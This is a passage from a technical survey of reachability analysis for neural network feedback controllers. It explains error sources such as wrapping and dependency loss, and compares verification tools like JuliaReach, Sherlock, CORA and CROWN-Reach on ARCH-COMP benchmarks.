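Here w₀ is the corresponding distance at the start, ν is the largest error in the verifier's bounds on the network, and d measures the uncertainty in the disturbance. The constants ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ measure how strongly the plant reacts to its input and to the disturbance.

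The rate c is a logarithmic norm of the embedding system, based on a vector's largest coordinate instead of its ordinary length. It equals the largest row sum of the system's matrix, using the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries. For the matrix [[−2, 1], [4, −5]], both rows give −1, so c = −1. For Moore's spring, c = 1, which is also the rate at which its boxes grow.

If c is negative, the effect of the initial width decays, and the remaining error stays below (ℓ₁ν + ℓ₂d)/|c|. But c is the worst value over all the boxes the loop visits, so a single region with weak contraction can make it positive. Computing c is also hard for a large network. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simpler estimate that adds the network's largest possible gain, times a constant, to the plant's own rate. This sum is never lower than the plant's own rate, so it cannot show that a controller stabilises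 an unstable plant.

The algorithm uses the theorem mainly to decide where to divide the set. It advances each cell through a fraction of the control period, measures the cell's growth and predicts its width at the end of the period. If the predicted width exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm goes back and splits the cell in half along every axis. On the double integrator, this gave a final area of 0.0075 in 0.83 seconds, compared with 0.0090 in 1.5 seconds for uniform division. Each split produces 2ⁿ cells in n dimensions, or 1,024 in ten, so the approach suits small systems best.

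The contraction condition also applies to other shapes. A tool can replace the box with the set of all x satisfying ‖α(x − c)‖ ≤ y, where c is a moving centre, the matrix α sets the shape and y sets the size. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) bounds the growth of y by a logarithmic norm times y, plus a term for disturbances. If α is constant and the logarithmic norm is negative, the set settles at a finite size.

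Alternatively, α can follow the linearised dynamics. *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (2025) shows that a polytope's offsets then stay constant if the system is linear and has no disturbances. This construction is a continuous-time relative of the parallelepiped method, so α can become nearly singular in the same way. *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (2026) applies it to systems with repeating motions.

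Engineers can also train the controller to make the loop contract. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a controller together with a measure of distance in which trajectories approach each other. During training, a verifier bounds a matrix over a region, and the loop contracts there if the matrix's logarithmic norm is never positive. Dependency loss can also make this test fail. In an example with one variable, two equivalent formulas give the ranges [−5.75, 1.5] and [−5, 0], and only the second proves contraction. With the better formula, they trained and certified a controller for a quadrotor model with ten state variables in under ten minutes. The certificate bounds the distance between two trajectories directly, with no enclosure at each step, but only while both trajectories and the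 shortest path between them stay inside the certified region.

### Why new error keeps arriving

Contraction removes old errors, but a loop with disturbances receives new ones in every cycle. Adding a constant d to the one-number model gives

e → ae + ce² + d.

With a = 0.8, c = 1 and d = 0.0075, the enclosure settles at a width of 0.05 if it starts below 0.15, and grows without limit if it starts above. Without the disturbance, the threshold was 0.2. If d is greater than 0.01, the enclosure diverges even when the initial state is known exactly. In general, the enclosure can stay bounded only if d is at most (1 − a)²/(4c).

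Wrapping also makes a convergent enclosure larger than necessary. Suppose a disturbance of up to ±d acts on both p and q, the coordinates in which the double integrator's boxes shrink. The true set settles at a half-width of about 3.5d, while a box redrawn at every step settles at nearly 20d. The boxes converge, but the safety proof may still fail if the unsafe states are only 10d away.

Relaxation error is a second source, and whether it stops depends on where the neurons switch. If the loop settles at a point inside one affine piece of the controller, a small enough box around that point crosses no switching surface. The ReLU gaps then disappear, and only wrapping and the plant's nonlinear terms remain. But some controllers switch exactly at the target. In a ReLU network without constant terms, every neuron that switches does so on a surface through the origin, so any box around the origin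 crosses these surfaces, however small. The two-neuron controller is such a network, which is why its enclosures never stop growing. Disturbances can have a similar effect when the switching surface is only near the target, because they prevent the box from shrinking enough to miss the surface.

On its way to the target, the set may cross many surfaces where the controller's slope changes, and coordinates that fit one piece of the controller may not fit the next. Each neuron that switches within the set also adds an independent error to the control input. With a single input and a linear plant, all these errors act along B, so a zonotope can merge them into one generator without loss. With several inputs, they can point in many directions. For example, if 50 neurons switch in one cycle, the zonotope for a plant with six variables and three inputs could gain 50 new generators, but a limit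 of order 5 allows only 30 in total. The tool then has to reduce the zonotope in that cycle, and the next cycle wraps whatever the reduction enclosed in a box.

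## How do verification tools carry the set's shape through the controller, and how well does it work?

The most direct way to analyse a neural feedback loop is to chain an existing tool for the plant with one for the network and pass sets between them. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan tried this in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (2019), using the Taylor model tool Flow* and Sherlock, which computes tight output ranges for ReLU networks. Their example was TORA, a cart on a spring that a network steadies by swinging a weight inside the cart. The network has 300 neurons and acts once per time unit. Although the initial set was only 0.01 wide in each of the four state variables, after two control cycles the enclosure was too large for the analysis to continue. In their main comparison, the chain failed on all ten problems.

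Schilling and colleagues describe a similar failure of NNV, a tool that combines zonotopes for the plant with star sets for the network. On the Unicycle benchmark, its enclosures lost precision quickly, and it ran out of memory before the end.

Both papers attribute the over-approximation to the wrapping effect, using the term broadly enough to include dependency loss. Much of the over-approximation comes from dependency loss, which a better shape for the state set can't fix, as the double integrator example shows. The tool also has to carry the controller's dependence on the state from the controller analysis to the plant analysis.

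### Converting only the control input

Schilling and colleagues use Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. Neither kind of set converts exactly into the other in general, so their algorithm, which they implemented in the toolbox JuliaReach, converts as little as possible. In each control cycle it does the following:

1. It encloses the state's Taylor model in a zonotope.
2. It passes this zonotope through the network, which gives a zonotope of control inputs.
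3. It converts the zonotope of inputs into a Taylor model.
4. It combines this with the state's original Taylor model and integrates the plant for one control period.

Their example for step 1 is the Taylor model

x = 1.7 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a²
y = 1.2 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.6b²,

with a and b between −1 and 1. The linear terms give the generators (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8) exactly. Each quadratic term lies between 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 ± 0.3, so the algorithm moves the centre to (2, 1.5) and adds a box with generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). If the Taylor model has a remainder, it goes into the same box. The result is a structured zonotope, which in n dimensions consists of n generators in any direction and an upright box.

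A structured zonotope converts back into a Taylor model without loss, because the box can serve as the remainder. In the example, this gives x = 2 − 0.5a + 0.4b + [−0.3, 0.3] and y = 1.5 + 0.3a + 0.8b + [−0.3, 0.3]. But the curvature is gone, and the remainder is large enough for wrapping to matter. JuliaReach avoids this for the state by using the zonotope from step 1 only to bound the network's output, then returning to the original Taylor model.

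Parts of the sets still end up in boxes. Step 1 boxes the nonlinear terms and the remainder, which loosens the bounds on the network but leaves the state set unchanged. Inside the network, each relaxed neuron can add a generator. JuliaReach then applies Girard's order reduction to obtain a structured zonotope, keeping m generators for m control inputs and boxing the rest. This box becomes a remainder in the next integration, where the plant's dynamics can wrap it. The plant's Taylor model also has a remainder.

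The conversion in step 3 expresses the m inputs in m symbols. If these symbols are independent of those used for the state, as the published description suggests, the combined model keeps the links among the state variables but pairs every state with every input, so dependency loss remains. With a single control input the loss would be complete, because a one-dimensional zonotope is an interval.

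### A polynomial in place of the network

Dutta and colleagues preserve the link by replacing the network with a polynomial that is valid on the current set of states. They added this method to Sherlock, which finds the polynomial and its error in three stages:

1. It evaluates the network at sample states and fits a polynomial by least squares. All the tests in their main comparison used quadratic polynomials.
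2. It approximates the polynomial by flat pieces, to within a chosen tolerance.
3. It encodes the network and the flat pieces in a mixed-integer program and finds the largest difference between them in each direction.

Adding the tolerance to this difference gives an interval guaranteed to cover the error. The polynomial and the interval together form a Taylor model of the controller. When Flow* substitutes the state's Taylor model into the controller's, the control input becomes a polynomial in the same symbols as the state.

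The first cycle of a TORA run shows how much of the link survives. With each state variable in an interval of width 0.1, Sherlock approximates the network's output as

0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The error is at most 0.018. Over the initial box, the linear terms vary by 0.217 in either direction, so the unknown part of the input is only about 8 percent as large as the part that Flow* can trace to the state. This run completed all 20 cycles in 37 seconds. Eight of the other problems took between 6.5 and 57 seconds, and Unicycle took 1,081 seconds, nearly all of it in Flow*.

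The method depends on a good polynomial fit. Dutta and colleagues warn that a large initial set requires a high-degree polynomial or a large error interval. They also report that the enclosure can grow very rapidly if trajectories move apart before they converge.

ReachNN* also replaces the whole network with a polynomial, but it uses a Bernstein polynomial built from the network's values on a grid. This works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. The error bound relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Schilling and colleagues note that estimates of this constant tend to be conservative, which makes the interval part larger than necessary.

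### JuliaReach and Sherlock on the same problems

Schilling and colleagues ran JuliaReach and the polynomial version of Sherlock on six problems from the 2021 ARCH-COMP:

| Problem | State variables | Control inputs | Cycles | Sherlock (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 2 | 50 | 526 | 93 |
| TORA | 4 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 2,040 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 1 | 50 | 4 | 1 |
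| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2 | 20 | diverged | 4 |
| Airplane | 12 | 6 | 20 | diverged | 29 |

In Unicycle, the car reaches its small target only at the last moment, so the proof requires tight enclosures over all 50 cycles. Starting from the whole initial set, JuliaReach proved the requirement for three of the four variables and narrowly missed it for the fourth. It proved all four after dividing the initial set into 24 boxes, and each box took about four seconds. Sherlock didn't need to divide the set, but it had to repeat its network analysis for each of the two control inputs.

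On TORA, JuliaReach had to split the initial set into many parts and took 68 times as long as Sherlock. Schilling and colleagues attribute this to coarse zonotope bounds on the network. Losing the dependence between state and control input could also explain the result, since TORA has only one control input and Sherlock's polynomial preserves that dependence.

Sherlock diverged on two of the three problems with several control inputs. On the double pendulum, it stopped after the first cycle. When Schilling and colleagues divided each dimension of the initial set into 30,000 pieces, it still diverged after seven cycles. Reducing the width 30,000-fold added six cycles, which corresponds to growth by a factor of roughly 5.6 per cycle, so dividing the set further would help little. On the airplane, Sherlock diverged after ten cycles.

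The last four rows compare only enclosures and running times because their controllers no longer satisfy the original specifications. Schilling and colleagues modified these controllers because Sherlock requires a ReLU at the network's output.

### Passing the set through the layers

Other tools follow the set through the network one layer at a time. The first version of Verisig does this by turning the network into a dynamical system. The sigmoid function s satisfies the differential equation s′ = s(1 − s), so Flow* can compute a neuron's output the same way it computes the plant's motion. This preserves the symbols, but the number of variables grows with the number of neurons, and the method doesn't work for ReLU networks.

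Verisig 2.0 passes Taylor models through the layers directly and uses shrink wrapping and preconditioning to control their remainders. It also needs smooth activation functions. POLAR-Express, by Wang and colleagues, also handles ReLU networks and keeps the remainders symbolic from layer to layer. In both tools, the control input reaches the plant as a polynomial in the state's symbols plus an interval that contains the neurons' approximation errors and any terms above the chosen polynomial order.

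CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant, so it doesn't have to convert sets between the two. It approximates each activation function with a polynomial, adds the approximation error as a new generator, and can refine these approximations automatically.

CROWN-Reach handles the network more simply, by inserting CROWN's linear bounds on each control input into Flow*'s Taylor models. Because the bounds are linear, the gap between them must cover any curvature in the controller. A tool can narrow this gap by dividing the initial set.

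RINO, which Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot presented in 2022, combines zonotopes with a Taylor expansion of the plant's motion in time. It represents the state and the control input as sums of the same generators, and adds new generators for the errors from nonlinear operations. Goubault and Putot reported precision similar to that of Verisig 2.0 and running times at least ten times shorter.

The designs differ in how they describe the controller:

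| Tool | What links the input to the state | What becomes an independent error |
|---|---|---|
| Sherlock, ReachNN* | One polynomial for the whole network | Its largest error on the current set |
| Verisig 2.0, POLAR-Express | Polynomials passed through each layer | Neuron errors and high-order terms |
| CORA | Shared coefficients of polynomial zonotopes | Neuron errors and reduced generators |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds | The gap between the bounds |
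| RINO | Shared generators of zonotopes | Errors of nonlinear operations |

Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, measured the precision of three of these tools on loops with sigmoid controllers. As a reference, they simulated 1,000 initial states from a grid and drew the smallest convex polygon around the resulting states. The table gives the area of each tool's enclosure relative to this polygon, along with the running time where they measured it:

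| Tool | Problem 1 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig 2.0 | 69 times (47 s) | 2.1 times (190 s) | 1.8 times (83 s) |
| Verisig, first version | no result | 4.9 times | 5.2 times |
| ReachNN* | 479 times (75 s) | 57 times (27 s) | 40 times (13,350 s) |

Passing Taylor models through the layers gave much tighter sets than fitting one polynomial to the whole network, although ReachNN* was faster on problem 5. But the experiment compares complete tools, so how they approximate the network may not explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues left Sherlock out of this comparison because its enclosures loosened quickly over many cycles.

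### Bounding each time directly from the initial set

DeepNNC, Zhang and colleagues' tool, computes every set directly from the initial set, so no surplus carries over from one set to the next. Entesari and Fazlyab also compute sets this way, using adaptive polytopes. DeepNNC treats the loop as a function from the initial state to the state at time t. For each time and each state variable, it searches over the initial set for the variable's smallest and largest values.

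With one uncertain variable, the search starts by simulating the loop from both ends of the initial interval. Suppose the final values at two neighbouring starting points a and b are φ(a) and φ(b), and the final value can change at most L times as fast as the starting point. Then no trajectory starting between them can end below

(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2.

For example, if the points are 0.1 apart, the final values are 1 and 1.2, and L is 4, the minimum between them is at least 0.9. DeepNNC simulates another trajectory in the interval with the lowest bound and repeats this until the bound is close enough to the lowest simulated value. With several uncertain variables, it nests one search inside another, so the number of simulations can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Ten simulations per variable would mean a million for six variables.

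The search works with any loop whose final state is a Lipschitz-continuous function of its initial state, and it needs no access to the network's weights. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepNNC was on average 768 times faster than ReachNN*, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 37 times faster than Sherlock. On the three problems above, the areas it computed were 26, 2.0 and 1.8 times that of the simulated polygon, so it was only slightly tighter than Verisig 2.0 on two of them.

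The weak point is the constant L, which DeepNNC estimates by multiplying the steepest slope between simulated points by a safety factor greater than 1. If the function is steeper somewhere between those points, the estimate may be too low, and the computed range may miss reachable states. The soundness proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that L is large enough, so the computed range is a rigorous enclosure only if that assumption holds.

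Zhang and colleagues also derive a guaranteed constant, but using it would reintroduce the growth that the method avoids. Over one control period τ, their formula gives

(LᵤLₙτ + 1)·e^(Lₓτ),

where Lᵤ and Lₓ bound the plant's sensitivity to its input and its state, and Lₙ bounds the network's sensitivity. This factor is never less than 1, because the formula does not account for feedback that cancels a deviation. For the double integrator and linear controller from the previous section, it is about 5.3 per cycle, although the true set shrinks by a factor of 0.671 per cycle in the long run. Multiplying the guaranteed constants over 20 cycles would therefore give a useless bound.

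### Carrying each error through the closed loop

Another approach is to store the error from each step separately and follow its effect through all later steps, including the controller's response. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this when planning a robot's motion in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*. Their method, GPUSLS-LEO, chooses a trajectory and a linear feedback rule that corrects deviations from it. Their neural networks model the plant, so their results do not directly measure how well the approach works for a neural controller.

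The method approximates the plant at step k by a linear system with matrices Aₖ and Bₖ. It puts the disturbance and the error of the linear approximation into a zonotope. If Φₖ,ⱼ describes how an error from step j affects the state at step k, and Ψₖ,ⱼ describes how the controller responds to it, the effect on the next state is

Φₖ₊₁,ⱼ = AₖΦₖ,ⱼ + BₖΨₖ,ⱼ.

The method adds the plant's response and the controller's correction before taking absolute values, so the two can cancel. To bound the state at step k, it multiplies each stored error by its map Φₖ,ⱼ, computes the half-widths of each result and adds them across all the errors. Symbolic remainders use the same principle, but here the maps explicitly include the feedback.

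For the double integrator with the linear controller u = Kx, the maps are the powers of A + BK. If each step adds an error box with half-width ε in both variables, the accumulated bounds settle at about 4.4ε for position and 3.8ε for velocity. Enclosing the set in a new box at every step instead makes the bounds grow without limit.

Nonlinearity can still make the errors reinforce one another, because the error of the linear approximation depends on how far the state may be from the planned trajectory, which depends on earlier errors. Fang and colleagues therefore alternate between improving the plan, the feedback and the error bounds. They prove that the computed sets contain every possible trajectory if the final solution satisfies all their conditions at once.

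They also tighten the bound on the approximation error. For plants given by formulas, they bound each second derivative over part of the box instead of all of it. For plants modelled by networks, they take CROWN's linear bounds and subtract the slope of the linear approximation. A similar calculation could bound how far a neural controller deviates from a linear feedback rule, and this deviation would count as one more error at each step.

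The number of maps grows with the square of the number of steps, so 50 steps require about 1,250 maps. Fang and colleagues compute them in parallel on graphics processors. They report planning up to 67 times per second and handle systems with up to 168 state variables. On a satellite model with seven state variables, accounting for the approximation error widened the sets by only 4 percent. The sets were on average 20 percent smaller than those from an earlier method that uses one error bound for the whole state space. They were 45 percent smaller than those from a version that uses ellipsoids, which cannot represent sums of errors exactly. All 84 simulated trajectories stayed inside the computed sets.

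### Results of the 2025 and 2026 competitions

ARCH-COMP now runs all tools in its category for neural network control systems on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2025) compares five tools on twelve benchmarks: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV and immrax, an interval and polytope tool by Harapanahalli and Coogan. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) repeats the comparison on the same benchmarks without NNV, and finds that the other four tools solved essentially the same problems as the year before.

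The table gives the 2026 running times in seconds for the main specifications that at least one tool verified or that remain open. The number in parentheses is the number of pieces into which the tool divided the initial set:

| Benchmark | Cycles | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
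| Unicycle | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Single pendulum | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 20 | unknown | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
| Attitude control | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | 30 | 412 (recursive) | 135 (640) | unknown |
| Navigation, robust controller | 30 | 2.3 | 22 (25) | 7.6 |
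| Spacecraft docking | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| CartPole, full initial set | 500 | no result | unknown | no result |

All four tools also verified TORA with its two smooth controllers. Several tools found trajectories showing that the airplane and the other double pendulum controller violate their specifications. The tools verified some versions of VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, and disproved others. Only docking and the full CartPole problem remain open.

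CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor benchmark in both competition years, whereas no tool obtained a conclusive result on it in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues. CORA took about half a minute each year, while CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with an initial set 100 times narrower in each of the six uncertain variables.

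A tool that loses dependencies between plant and network can still verify some problems if it divides the initial set into small enough pieces. In the 2025 results reported by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, NNV, which chains separate analyses of the plant and network, verified the single pendulum after dividing its initial set into 1,400 regions, which took 99 seconds. CROWN-Reach verified it in 0.6 seconds without division. NNV also verified the adaptive cruise controller, the robust navigation controller and all three TORA controllers.

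The results for immrax are not directly comparable with those of the other tools, because immrax assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of holding each input for a control period. Under this assumption, the single pendulum violates its specification, although the other tools prove that the sampled version is safe. For attitude control, the results tables in both reports list a violation for immrax, but the accompanying text describes a successful verification.

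JuliaReach's older running times are out of date. TORA took 2,040 seconds in the original paper, 232 by 2025 and 66 by 2026. Unicycle took 93, 16 and 7 seconds. The original paper used a laptop, so only the 2025 and 2026 times come from the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) already lists JuliaReach's TORA result among speed-ups of up to ten times. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the 2026 improvement to rewritten Taylor model libraries rather than a new way of passing sets through the controller.

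### Why some problems remain unsolved

Neither competition report attributes a failure to wrapping. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute NNV's unsolved cases to the "conservativeness of the approach", which could include any mixture of wrapping, dependency loss and relaxation error. For CartPole, where a network balances a pole on a moving cart, both reports suggest that frequent control steps may make the analysis more conservative.

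Growth from cycle to cycle matters most in CartPole. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times, while the other benchmarks in the table have at most 50 cycles. The cart's position may start anywhere within 0.1 of the centre, but after eight seconds it must stay within 0.001. The enclosure must therefore become 100 times narrower in 400 cycles, shrinking by about 1.1 percent per cycle on average. Even a small overestimate at each cycle can cancel this contraction. CORA verified the problem in 227 seconds with an initial set 40 percent as wide in each dimension, or 2.6 percent of the full volume. Success on a smaller set suggests that errors which increase with the set's size play a part, but it does not show how much of the error comes from wrapping and how much from relaxation.

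The reports are less consistent about docking, in which one spacecraft approaches another. Both summaries attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety specification, which limits the approaching spacecraft's speed to 0.2 + 2nd, where d is its distance from the target and n is 0.001027. But the CORA team reports that the enclosure explodes over time, even though simulated trajectories appear stable. The specification cannot cause that growth, although it can make the enclosure hard to check.

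The narrow margin below the benchmark's speed limit may also help explain these results. At one corner of the initial set, the spacecraft is at distance 99 and moves at speed 0.396, while the limit there is 0.403, so a proof can tolerate very little overestimation at the start. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the initial velocity range, which lowers the highest initial speed to 0.198 and leaves a much wider margin.

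The plant's rotation is unlikely to cause the explosion. The plant turns the velocity at a rate of only 2n, or about 5 degrees over the full 40 seconds. Even if the boxes were redrawn at very short steps, this rotation would widen the velocity bounds by less than 10 percent. Most of the excess must therefore arise when the network closes the loop, through relaxation error, dependency loss or wrapping of the combined motion. The published results do not show how much each contributes.

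The two navigation controllers give clearer evidence that the network itself matters. They share the same architecture, robot, initial set and number of cycles. The developers trained one on individual states and the other on sets of states, to make it less sensitive to uncertainty. CORA verified the controller trained on sets about 180 times faster and without dividing the initial set. A less sensitive controller can reduce relaxation error, but it also changes the closed-loop motion, so the comparison does not separate the effect of relaxation error from that of wrapping.
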